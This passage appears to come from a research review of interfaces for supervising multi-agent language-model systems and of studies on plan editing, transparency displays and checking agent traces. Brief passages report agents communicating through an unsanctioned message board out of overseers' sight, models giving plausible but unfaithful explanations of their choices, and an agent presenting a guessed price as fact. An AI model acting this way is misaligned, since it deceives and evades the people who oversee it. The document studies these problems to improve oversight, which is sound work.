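He and colleagues expected people to make better plans with the merge and split tools and with feedback on a selected part. They tested this with 13 people from an industry research lab, most of whom used language models constantly. Each person received eight plans, which could contain errors, for answering questions such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books. They had to fix each plan and get the right answer. For four questions they had all the tools, and for the other four they had a basic version that offered only single edits and feedback on the whole plan.

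| Average | Basic version | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (1–7) | 4.39 | 3.92 |
| Mental effort of written feedback (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.15 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier and slightly reduced the number of rounds, but participants carried out more operations with them, and neither the plans nor the answers improved. These figures don't show that the tools did harm, because they were not tested for significance and the difference in correct answers was only four questions out of 52.

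Even with the basic version, the plans contained nearly every essential step, so they had little room to improve. Across the 52 questions done with that version, the plans lacked five essential steps in total, but 15 answers were wrong. At least ten of those answers must therefore have come from plans with every essential step. The errors may have been in the details of a step or in how an agent carried it out, and a supervisor who read only the names of the steps would have approved those plans.

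### Effort, control and risk

Participants combined the tools. They often used written feedback for a large change, corrected the details by hand and ran the plan again. They found direct edits closer to what they intended, but more work. Feedback on the whole plan took little effort to write, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the model would ruin parts that were already right. Seven of the 13 preferred a compromise for changing a plan's structure, in which they let the model merge or split tasks.

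Of 178 feedback messages, 169 told the model what to change, such as which step to split, and only nine described a problem and left the solution to the model. People may therefore find it hard to keep to the strategic role that OrchVis reserves for them. But these participants were supposed to fix faulty plans, which encourages detailed instructions, and most of them knew language models well.

The tools made changes easier to write but not easier to check. As sessions went on, He and colleagues saw participants check intermediate results less often and accept answers that looked plausible. They attribute this to fatigue, since sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. They also report that trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the lower rating is for the accuracy of language models in general and the higher one is for the merge and split tools. The decline in checking is more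 worrying, although the researchers didn't measure its size.

### Revising the whole plan or only a part

To find out which kind of feedback a language model handles better, He and colleagues took 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways, for example by removing a step or changing its agent. This gave them 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction that would reverse the damage. The model either rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only the selected part, or produced a list of edits for software to apply. For the maths questions, the researchers also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers:

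| Damage to undo | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten, with the full plan visible | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Wrong description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Wrong agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Consecutive steps to merge | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Parallel steps to merge | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
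| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

Rewriting the whole plan was clearly the most accurate on average, but nearly all of its lead over rewriting a part comes from two kinds of damage. For the other three, the averages are almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. Repairing the first two means adding a missing step or merging parallel ones, which often changes how the selected part connects to the rest of the plan. When the model rewrote only a part, it had to keep those connections fixed and usually couldn't see the steps at the other end. Showing it the full plan helped, but rewriting the whole plan was still more accurate.

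The list of edits lets the supervisor inspect each change. But an early mistake could make later edits wrong or impossible, and software could not apply 53 of the 250 lists. The averages leave out repairs that failed in this way. If they are counted as wrong answers, the accuracy of the edit lists falls from 55% to about 44%.

Rewriting only part of the plan necessarily left the rest unchanged. Rewriting the whole plan also left 97.3% to 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the damage. The participants' fear that the model would ruin the plan therefore seems exaggerated for small plans and precise instructions. But in a plan with 100 steps, a rate of 97.3% would mean two or three unwanted changes, which the supervisor would have to find.

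A system could rewrite the whole plan and show the supervisor only what has changed. She would get the more accurate revision without rereading everything, and could easily spot any change outside the part she meant to revise. He et al. recommend previewing changes this way, along with automatic warnings about disconnected steps and mismatched inputs and outputs, but they haven't tested whether either helps people make better plans.

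The planted errors were easier to repair than real ones. The researchers collected 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced by itself. Feedback on the whole plan led to 20 correct answers, and feedback on a selected part led to one. Another language model wrote the feedback and chose the part to revise, so a person might do better. Most of the faults were wrong connections and mismatched inputs or outputs, and the overall logic was usually sound. The mismatched dates are one such fault, and they are easy to miss when every step and arrow in the diagram looks reasonable.

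Newer models also make fewer faulty plans. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 plans that were faulty or unreadable, GPT-4o-mini produced 28, and GPT-5-mini produced five. A supervisor with a recent model would mostly review plans that need no correction, at least for questions as simple as these.

### Changing the plan after work has begun

OrchVis has users agree on goals early, but people often learn what they want by seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers that allows for this. The user and one agent share a plan of editable steps, and the user can assign each step to the agent or to herself. She can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and correct a step's output before the next step uses it. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

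Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants edited 28 of 86 steps and spent 34% of the session reading output, compared with 54% with the chat. As in the AMBIPOM study, people used the extra control, but there was no clear evidence that the results were better.

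Early results often changed what the participants wanted from later steps. One researcher repeated a search to cover preferred publications, then revised the rest of the plan. Some participants wanted to keep steps that Cocoa had replaced, because the steps' output was still useful. In exploratory work like this, agreeing on goals early can prevent gross misunderstandings, but the supervisor also needs to be able to change the goals later.

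Assigning steps also lets users set the agent's autonomy separately for each step. In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious and had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments, running experiments and reading papers closely. Short lab studies may therefore overestimate how much people want to delegate.

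When the plan is sound but the agents misunderstand each other, the supervisor may have to correct their messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers edit messages the agents have already sent. It saves every agent's state before each message. After an edit, it restores the agents to that point, runs them again and keeps the old version for comparison. The web-shop developer could use it to see what would have happened if the orchestrator had told the backend agent to store dates as text.

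Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions that a team of five agents had answered wrongly, in 71 and 90 messages. Six people looked for the errors and read for about ten minutes before they tried an edit. Eight others then received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one of the questions. Of their 24 edits, 14 gave an agent more specific instructions. They rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight got the right answer.

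Participants often knew what had gone wrong but couldn't fix it. The web-browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, and some participants gave it several at once. The agents' responses also varied from run to run, so people couldn't always tell whether an edit had made any difference. The two participants who succeeded had both edited messages near the beginning, where a change affects everything that follows. This fits the advice to correct the plan as early as possible, though two people are too few to prove it.

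Going back also has limits. AGDebugger restores a web-browsing agent to the page it was on, but not everything that was happening on that page, and it can't recall an email an agent has sent. Epperson and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards for irreversible actions, such as monitoring or stricter constraints.

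## What the display should tell the supervisor

A supervisor can correct a plan or an agent's message only after she notices that something is wrong. The web-shop developer's three agents could all report good progress all afternoon while the mismatched dates spread from the server code to the tests. Whether she notices the mismatch depends partly on which facts the display shows her.

### A model with three levels

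Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what an operator needs to know about an agent. They turned Endsley's three parts of situation awareness into three levels of what the display shows about the agent. (These levels have nothing to do with levels of autonomy.) For the web shop, the messages might look like this:

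| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents' current state, goals and plan | "Backend agent: server code, step 3 of 5. Frontend agent: page, step 2 of 4. Tests start when both finish." |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan, and the constraints behind it | "Backend agent stores dates as numbers because they sort faster. Frontend agent expects text because the shop's other pages use it." |
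| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Ready for testing in 20 minutes. Uncertain: no agent has opened the page with data from the server." |

At level 1 everything looks fine. The developer can find the fault in the level 2 message, but only by comparing its two sentences. She learns from the level 3 message that the page may fail, but not why. This message is also the hardest to produce. Both agents are confident, so software that relied on their forecasts would predict success. To produce the warning, it would have to track which connections between the agents' work had been tested.

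In Endsley's account, each part of situation awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. If an agent wants to delete old searches within the next minute, the developer needs to know what it will delete and what will stop working, and the display can show the reasons later.

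They want trust to match reliability, and do not expect transparency to increase trust. A display that reveals an agent's frequent mistakes should make people trust that agent less. A good display helps the operator accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. They expect more information to mean more work for the operator, unless the software does part of that work, such as calculating the chance of success.

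The same group later concluded that the model was too one-sided. According to Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, work up to 2018 showed that the model should also cover how people affect the agent, so that people and agents understand each other. The web-shop developer might want to see how her agents have interpreted her request, as well as what they are doing about it.

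### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as the next best. Participants also received information the agent lacked, such as intelligence reports, and in three of every eight missions this information made the second plan better. A person who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

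Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, drawn as a pie chart of the weight it gave to the vehicles' speed, capability and sensor coverage. The third added predicted outcomes and made uncertain ones translucent, for instance when wind might slow an aircraft.

Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Cha and colleagues report that showing the agent's reasons improved performance and that adding its predictions then helped very little. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports, however, that trust rose only with the third display. The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so the rise in trust is not in itself an improvement by the standard of Chen and colleagues.

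The reasons probably helped because they showed what the agent had taken into account. If it chose a plan because of the vehicles' speed, the operator can see that a new report of flooding on the road undermines that choice. A developer who knows that the shop's pages use text for dates could likewise check the backend agent's reason against that fact.

The finding that transparency required no extra time or effort is less certain to apply to a developer who reads the reasons of four agents while unanswered questions accumulate. Participants compared two plans at a time and had two minutes for each mission.

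Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, then redesigned the display and tested uncertainty separately from predictions. The earlier display's pie charts had forced people to compare the plans one feature at a time, and people had hardly looked at the map. The new display showed both plans as circles on the same four scales (time, coverage, fuel and general capability), with the most important scale on the left. A hollow circle marked an uncertain prediction, and a line of text at the same height explained the cause of the uncertainty.

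This time, showing uncertainty did improve performance, although people seemed to find the display less usable. The improvement may have come from explaining the uncertainty. Cha and colleagues conclude that marking an outcome as uncertain is especially useful when the display can state why, as in "the condition of the road near the east gate is unknown". An operator can act on that by asking someone about the road. However, the displays in the two experiments also differed in several other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

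### Watching a robot at a glance

Showing uncertainty was less useful in a second series of experiments that Cha and colleagues also describe. Participants monitored a small simulated robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Soldiers who may come under fire have little time to read, so the display had to make sense at a glance.

In the first of these experiments, each person saw one of three displays. People who saw the robot's state and reasons trusted it more than people who saw only its state, and more than people who also saw predictions and uncertainty. Situation awareness and workload hardly differed between the groups. In the second experiment, every participant used four displays. Adding predictions to the state and reasons raised both situation awareness and trust. When the display also showed uncertainty, neither was significantly higher than with the simplest displays.

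Cha and colleagues attribute the contrast with the planning task to time pressure. That is plausible, but the robot's display also showed uncertainty differently. A solid square next to a battery symbol meant the robot would certainly lose one unit of energy, and a faint square meant it might lose another. The display gave no cause. Either the time pressure or the missing explanation could account for the contrast.

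A third experiment added the logic behind the robot's goals, reasons and predictions to the display, and made the robot err in some sessions. For example, when the squad crawled under an obstacle, the robot might conclude that the soldiers were taking cover from gunfire and begin to evade an enemy who wasn't there. The extra explanation improved neither performance nor people's awareness of what the robot was doing and why, though the task may have been too easy to show a benefit. After the robot made mistakes, people continued to rate it as less reliable even when it made no errors, and they lost confidence in their own ability to judge it. Their view of the robot recovered gradually as it continued to behave well.

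### RoboLeader and the wrong kind of detail

A developer who works through an orchestrator supervises the sub-agents indirectly. *Human-Agent Teaming for Effective Multirobot Management* describes the equivalent arrangement for robots, in which a person controls several vehicles through one intermediary agent. The Army's version was RoboLeader, which monitored threats to a convoy of three vehicles and suggested route changes.

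Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, report two experiments in which participants accepted or rejected suggestions from the fallible agent RoboLeader while watching for threats. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, which uses the same kind of task, RoboLeader's advice was right 66% of the time. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as the sign of complacency. Different groups received different amounts of RoboLeader's reasoning.

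In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the one RoboLeader proposed. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning made them less complacent. But when they were also given information they weren't sure how to interpret, they became more complacent again, their performance fell, and their trust matched RoboLeader's reliability less well. The same might happen to the developer if the orchestrator added that its reason for a change came from an hour-old file. She would have to decide whether an hour matters, and if she couldn't, she might just accept the change.

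In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect, probably because people who can compare the routes themselves have less need of an argument for one of them. Differences between the participants mattered more. Wright and colleagues add that more information about the situation may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations.

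A developer could in principle read the code herself. When she supervises several agents, she rarely has the time, so in practice she depends mostly on the agents' accounts.

### How general these findings are

Bhaskara reviewed the five studies that had varied an agent's transparency in this way by 2017. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but the most detailed display sometimes made it worse. Response time and workload did not seem to change. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and the results for trust and usability conflicted.

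The studies are also closely related, since Jessie Chen, lead author on the 2014 model, co-authored all five. Cha and colleagues explain that the base-defence and squad-robot experiments used university participants and displays simplified for people without military experience. These choices are reasonable for a research programme, but they leave open how experts would respond to displays they use every day.

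Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. The case for showing reasons is therefore fairly good when the supervisor has time and knows something the agent doesn't, but weaker when the agent is nearly always right. In these experiments about a third of the advice was wrong, so people had many chances to benefit from reading an explanation. If an agent errs once in a hundred decisions, the supervisor has to read about a hundred explanations to catch one mistake.

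### Six ways to draw the work

The model does not specify how to display the information. Displays for groups of agents mostly use one or more of six forms, each of which leaves out some information to make certain questions easy to answer.

| Form | What the supervisor sees quickly | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal tree | Which goals the agents have met | The steps, and faults that no goal covers |
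| Plan graph | Which tasks a mistake would affect | How long tasks take, and links outside the plan |
| Timeline | What is late and when she will be busy | Why one task has to wait for another |
| Status board | Which agent is working, stuck or finished | Whether the agents' results fit together |
| Message log | What the agents wrote to one another, in order | The important message among hundreds, and assumptions no agent wrote down |
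| Detail on demand | Whatever she selects | Whatever she has no reason to select |

With the mismatched dates, a status board would show two healthy agents and a third with passing tests. A timeline would show all three on schedule. The plan graph would have an arrow in the right place, but the arrow would look the same whether or not the output had the right format. The log might contain both formats, separated by several hundred lines.

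A plan graph can also mislead the supervisor about which agents are communicating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board during an incident that July. A diagram of planned links does not show such traffic. Software could draw a second graph from the files and network connections the agents actually used, but it would miss any channel that nobody had thought to record.

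Detail on demand, which Shneiderman recommended and OrchVis's panel uses, may not solve this problem. Tatasciore and colleagues found that people who could choose how much the system explained did not use the automation more accurately than people with a fixed setting. Participants chose between levels of transparency, which is not quite the same as clicking on a node, but the difficulty is probably similar. The developer has to suspect a problem before she looks for it, and if the tests pass, she has no reason to suspect one.

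Some information should therefore appear without a click. Cha and colleagues list thirteen principles of display design from a textbook by Wickens and colleagues, and one applies directly to the dates. If a person has to combine two facts to do a task, the display should put them close together or link them visually. A plan graph could do this by labelling each arrow with the format one agent produces and the format the next one expects. A supervisor would notice the mismatch much more easily from "Number → text" on a single arrow than from two correct entries in separate traces.

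The display should also show what will happen, so that the supervisor doesn't have to work it out. In an example from Cha and colleagues, a map for supervising a swarm of drones shades the area each drone will cover and leaves blank the area its battery won't allow it to reach. A yellow line marks the stretch where a drone can still reach its next point but can't get home. The operator sees the consequence of a low battery instead of a percentage. Similarly, a plan graph could fade the tasks that the agents can't finish within the remaining time or budget.

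Differences between high percentages are easy to underestimate. The figures 95% and 99% look close, but an agent with a 95% chance of success fails five times as often as one with a 99% chance. Cha and colleagues cite evidence that people decide no better with numerical probabilities than with phrases such as "somewhat likely". In one experiment, people had to tell hostile objects, marked with a skull and crossbones, from friendly ones, marked with a dove. They did better when the display only blurred uncertain symbols than when it also showed the probabilities. The developer's display could give an uncertain task a blurred or broken outline and state the cause next to it.

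### What early adopters want to see

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people who build and use groups of language-model agents what transparency meant to them. All worked for one large technology company. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five included product managers and designers. Each had built at least a prototype for use in their daily work.

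Their answers differed widely. For one participant, transparency meant reproducibility, with the code and models published so that others could get the same results. Several wanted to see the agents' inner workings for debugging. Others wanted to be told a product's boundaries, including what it can't do. Participants who worked under strict compliance rules wanted an audit trail showing how the agents reached an answer and which data they had used.

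Some participants saw transparency as a matter of visualisation. One proposed that the display should reflect how the agents work, with a group chat for agents that talk in a group and a directed graph for agents that follow a business process. Another objected that a conversation between agents needn't look like a chat to the user. The objection has some force, since a chat is just a message log with a friendlier layout and is no shorter. A third participant complained that agents "talk a lot" and wanted to be able to jump to particular points in the conversation.

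Most of these wishes go beyond what a supervisor needs on her screen while the agents work. She needs to know the agents' limits before she delegates. If the web shop's test-writing agent had come with a warning that it couldn't reach the real server, the developer might have supplied real data at the start. An audit trail is mostly useful after the work is done. The three-level model covers what she needs to see while the agents are working.

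The wishes can also conflict. Naik and colleagues point out that details for developers may overwhelm users, while summaries for users may leave out what an auditor needs. The web-shop developer is both a user and a developer, so a system could show her a short summary while the agents are running and keep the complete record for debugging, as ParallelPilot does with its three lengths of log.

The "catch-22" in the title came from a participant who thought companies need transparency before they can rely on agents in the long run, but new customers first want proof that the agents work. Another said developers usually think about transparency only when something goes wrong. That is a poor time to start, because developers can use a log to explain a failure only if the log was already running when the failure happened.

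Thirteen people from one company can't represent everyone who supervises agents, and the interviews recorded what they wanted without testing whether it would help them. The RoboLeader experiments showed that more information can make decisions worse.

### Stated reasons and actual ones

An agent built on a language model can easily fill in level 2 of the display, because it will explain any decision in fluent sentences, but the explanation may not be true. In the base-defence experiments, the display could show the weights behind a recommendation because the agent had a short list of factors. A language model has no such list and reaches a decision through calculations on billions of numbers. It writes an explanation by the same process, as further text that fits what came before.

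Training can make an agent's explanations more convincing without making them more accurate, since people usually judge whether an explanation sounds right and cannot compare it with the calculation behind the agent's choice. If the developer asks the backend agent why it stored dates as numbers, it may answer that numbers sort faster. That is a good reason, but the agent may have copied the format from a file it had just read, and it would still have given the same explanation.

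In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments about the subject that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which may reveal more of it, but a reader still can't tell from the text what is missing.

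When there is an orchestrator, the developer may read its summary of the backend agent's reason, so even an accurate reason can change before it reaches her. The RoboLeader results suggest that reasons influence people most when they can't see the situation for themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice that a reason is false.

The display can reduce this dependence by showing facts that the surrounding software has recorded, such as which files an agent opened, what it received from other agents and which tests it ran. Similarly, one of the early adopters wanted to know at every moment what an agent knows when it makes a decision. For the web shop, the display might read: "Test-writing agent opened the page's code. It did not open the server code. It created its own sample data." These statements don't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge, and they point more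 directly to the fault than its explanation would. They show what information the agent had but not how the agent used it, and the developer still has to realise why the unopened file matters.

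## Whether seeing the agents' steps helps people find errors

Feeling informed, finding an error and correcting it are different things, and a display can help with one without helping with the others. The web-shop developer might read that the test-writing agent made up its own data, feel that she knows what happened and approve the work without noticing that the dates don't match. Or she might notice the mismatch but fail to get the agents to agree on a date format. A questionnaire can measure whether people feel informed. To measure whether people find errors, researchers need to give them work with known faults, and to measure correction, they have to let people change the result.

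### Magentic-UI

Several of the most direct tests used *Magentic-UI*, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The orchestrator can also give a step of the plan to the user, but its instructions limit this to asking for clarification, or for help after the other agents have failed.

Suppose someone wants museum tickets. In co-planning, she edits the proposed steps before work starts, perhaps to require that the agents use the museum's own website. While the agents work, she can pause them or take over the browser, then let them continue. The system asks for her approval before an irreversible action such as paying. She can run other tasks in parallel, and a marker shows which ones need her input. At the end she gets a summary with the answer, and can ask questions about it or go back through the steps.

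One half of the window lists the agents' actions in words, and the other shows the live browser and stored screenshots. When a step of the plan is finished, its actions fold into a short summary. A progress bar counts the finished steps.

Watching the agents live may not be enough to notice a problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a similar split screen. Eight participants switched between the agent's text and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

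### Small errors in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Typical fault |
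|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to some of the recipes |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find |

These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them. The aquarium task separates failing to notice a mistake from failing to correct it. The agent guessed the youth price in six attempts, and only three of the six participants noticed. None of those three reached the correct answer.

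Some participants saw a warning sign and ignored it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The study tested only one display, so it can't show how many errors the trace helped people catch. It is closer than the later two studies to supervising several agents, because participants followed three tasks. But the tasks were unrelated, so one agent's mistake couldn't affect another's work.

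Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 web-agent runs by hand and found that, on average, only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in a run were needed to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it. One felt that following it closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

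### Three ways to shorten the trace

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three summaries. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
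| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | The answer and its reasons, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements the answer must meet, and assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

With the specification, people also accepted every right answer, so it did not simply make them suspicious of everything. But each rate for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgements, and people caught 9 errors with the flowchart and 15 with the specification. They also used each summary on different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. People spent the longest with the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

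Eight participants ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer. On average, they ranked the full trace first, just ahead of the specification. They valued the trace's detail, although people in the first study had missed errors while using it.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Six of the 12 participants explained at least one wrong judgement by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For the aquarium, a sensible method is to look up both kinds of ticket, multiply the daily price by the number of visits and subtract. The agent followed this method but used a guessed price. A flowchart of its actions looks the same whether the price is real or invented, so the reader approves the method, which she would have chosen herself, without checking how the agent carried it out.

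The full trace records the guess, but among dozens of other statements. A trace detailed enough to include the faulty action is too long for most people to read carefully, and a shorter summary can leave the action out.

Showing the agent's process can still help people find errors. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. People can spot a missing step in a process summary much more easily than a badly executed one.

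A requirement helps people find bad execution because they can compare it with the result. "The price is for a Friday" can be false even if every step looks right. Assumptions help because they state choices that may not appear in the trace. The transparency model's second level also covers reasons and constraints, but an agent may give no reason for something it didn't treat as a choice. For the web shop, the line "Assumes that the server sends dates as text" would give the developer a specific claim to check.

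The method depends on someone listing the right assumptions. The researchers wrote theirs by hand, and some participants worried that a short list meant something was missing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for software that would write such lists. It tests whether a monitor can find important choices an agent didn't mention and point to evidence the user can check.

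### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the person to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

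| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the scores' standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. This lets researchers compare effects on seconds, percentages and ratings. For the time taken to find an error, the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, so:

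g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8)/61.7 = −0.65

The factor 0.97 corrects for the fact that studies with small samples tend to overestimate such effects. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

With only 12 people, the intervals are wide. The true effect on time could range from a large saving to a slight loss, and the effect on accuracy from a medium loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only just. The calculations for time and confidence also treat the judgements as independent, although each person made several. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 on accuracy, a study would need roughly 240 people to try both interfaces, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's two scores. With 12 people, the effect would have to be about 0.9 for the same chance of detection.

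Even the small rise in accuracy came from accepting more right answers rather than finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They accepted all 24 right answers with the combined interface, compared with 22 using the ordinary trace. The combined interface apparently reassured people about both right and wrong answers.

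The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers had copied them from the trace, so the interface showed a green tick even where the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check the parts where they could be certain, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. However, many did the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

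The second and third studies tested only how people review finished work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and monitored it as it worked. If these practices prevent an error, the supervisor doesn't have to find it in the trace.

### When the person changes the requirements

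If a list of requirements helps people, software could check it for them, as OrchVis's verifier is meant to do. But participants in the first study often changed their requirements after seeing some results. Several added dishes once they had seen the menu. One participant asked for all six tuna recipes, received five, and decided this was "probably good enough". A verifier using the original requirements would have rejected that result, and it would have accepted a pizza order that no longer matched what the person wanted.

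Other requirements had no single correct version. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. Magentic-UI was also inconsistent. It assumed that the family lived in Washington State when pricing a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, but not when pricing the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box.

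An automatic verifier can thus only check whether a result meets the requirements as written. Participants asked to be able to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. This would keep the requirements closer to what participants wanted, but they would still have to look at the results to notice that they had changed their minds.

### Newer and larger studies

HANSEL replaces most of the trace of an agent's steps with the few web pages the agent relied on. The pages are live and keep the agent's filters and search terms, so a person can change a wrong filter and see the right result. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and submitted the answer they believed was correct. Correct submissions took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary chat that had source links and a trace.

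The other results resemble those of the combined interface. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, but the share of correct submissions did not rise significantly (75.0% to 82.1%). Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that partly contradicts this pattern. In it, 125 people looked for mistakes in a language model's solutions to school maths problems. Those who read plain text found 73.5% of the errors, while those who used an interactive graph found 85.6% and were slightly faster.

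The graph did best in the maths experiment, whereas the flowchart did worst with Magentic-UI. One likely reason is that the maths graph showed every value and calculation, so readers could see a wrong number, while the flowchart named the agent's actions without showing how well it had performed them. The maths solutions also had only four to seven steps, most contained a planted error, and readers could check them against the problem on the same screen. An agent's mistake, by contrast, may depend on a web page it never opened. The experiment is good evidence that layout can help people find errors when the display contains everything they need, but it is weaker evidence about long traces.

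None of these experiments planted a fault in how two agents' work fit together, so research on traces has hardly tested cases like the developer's mismatched dates.

### From checking to correcting

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 people with at least basic Python skills from their first check of a coding agent's code to its repair. Each person completed six short tasks with the agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, one that passed all the checks provided. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

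In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers recorded how far participants got in the 71 cases with a usable result:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 |
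| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, bringing the total fixed to 28. Of the 43 that remained, no check exposed 34, participants misread the evidence for five, and they recognised but failed to fix four. Nearly everyone did some checking, so counting how often people inspect an agent's work would not have revealed the problem.

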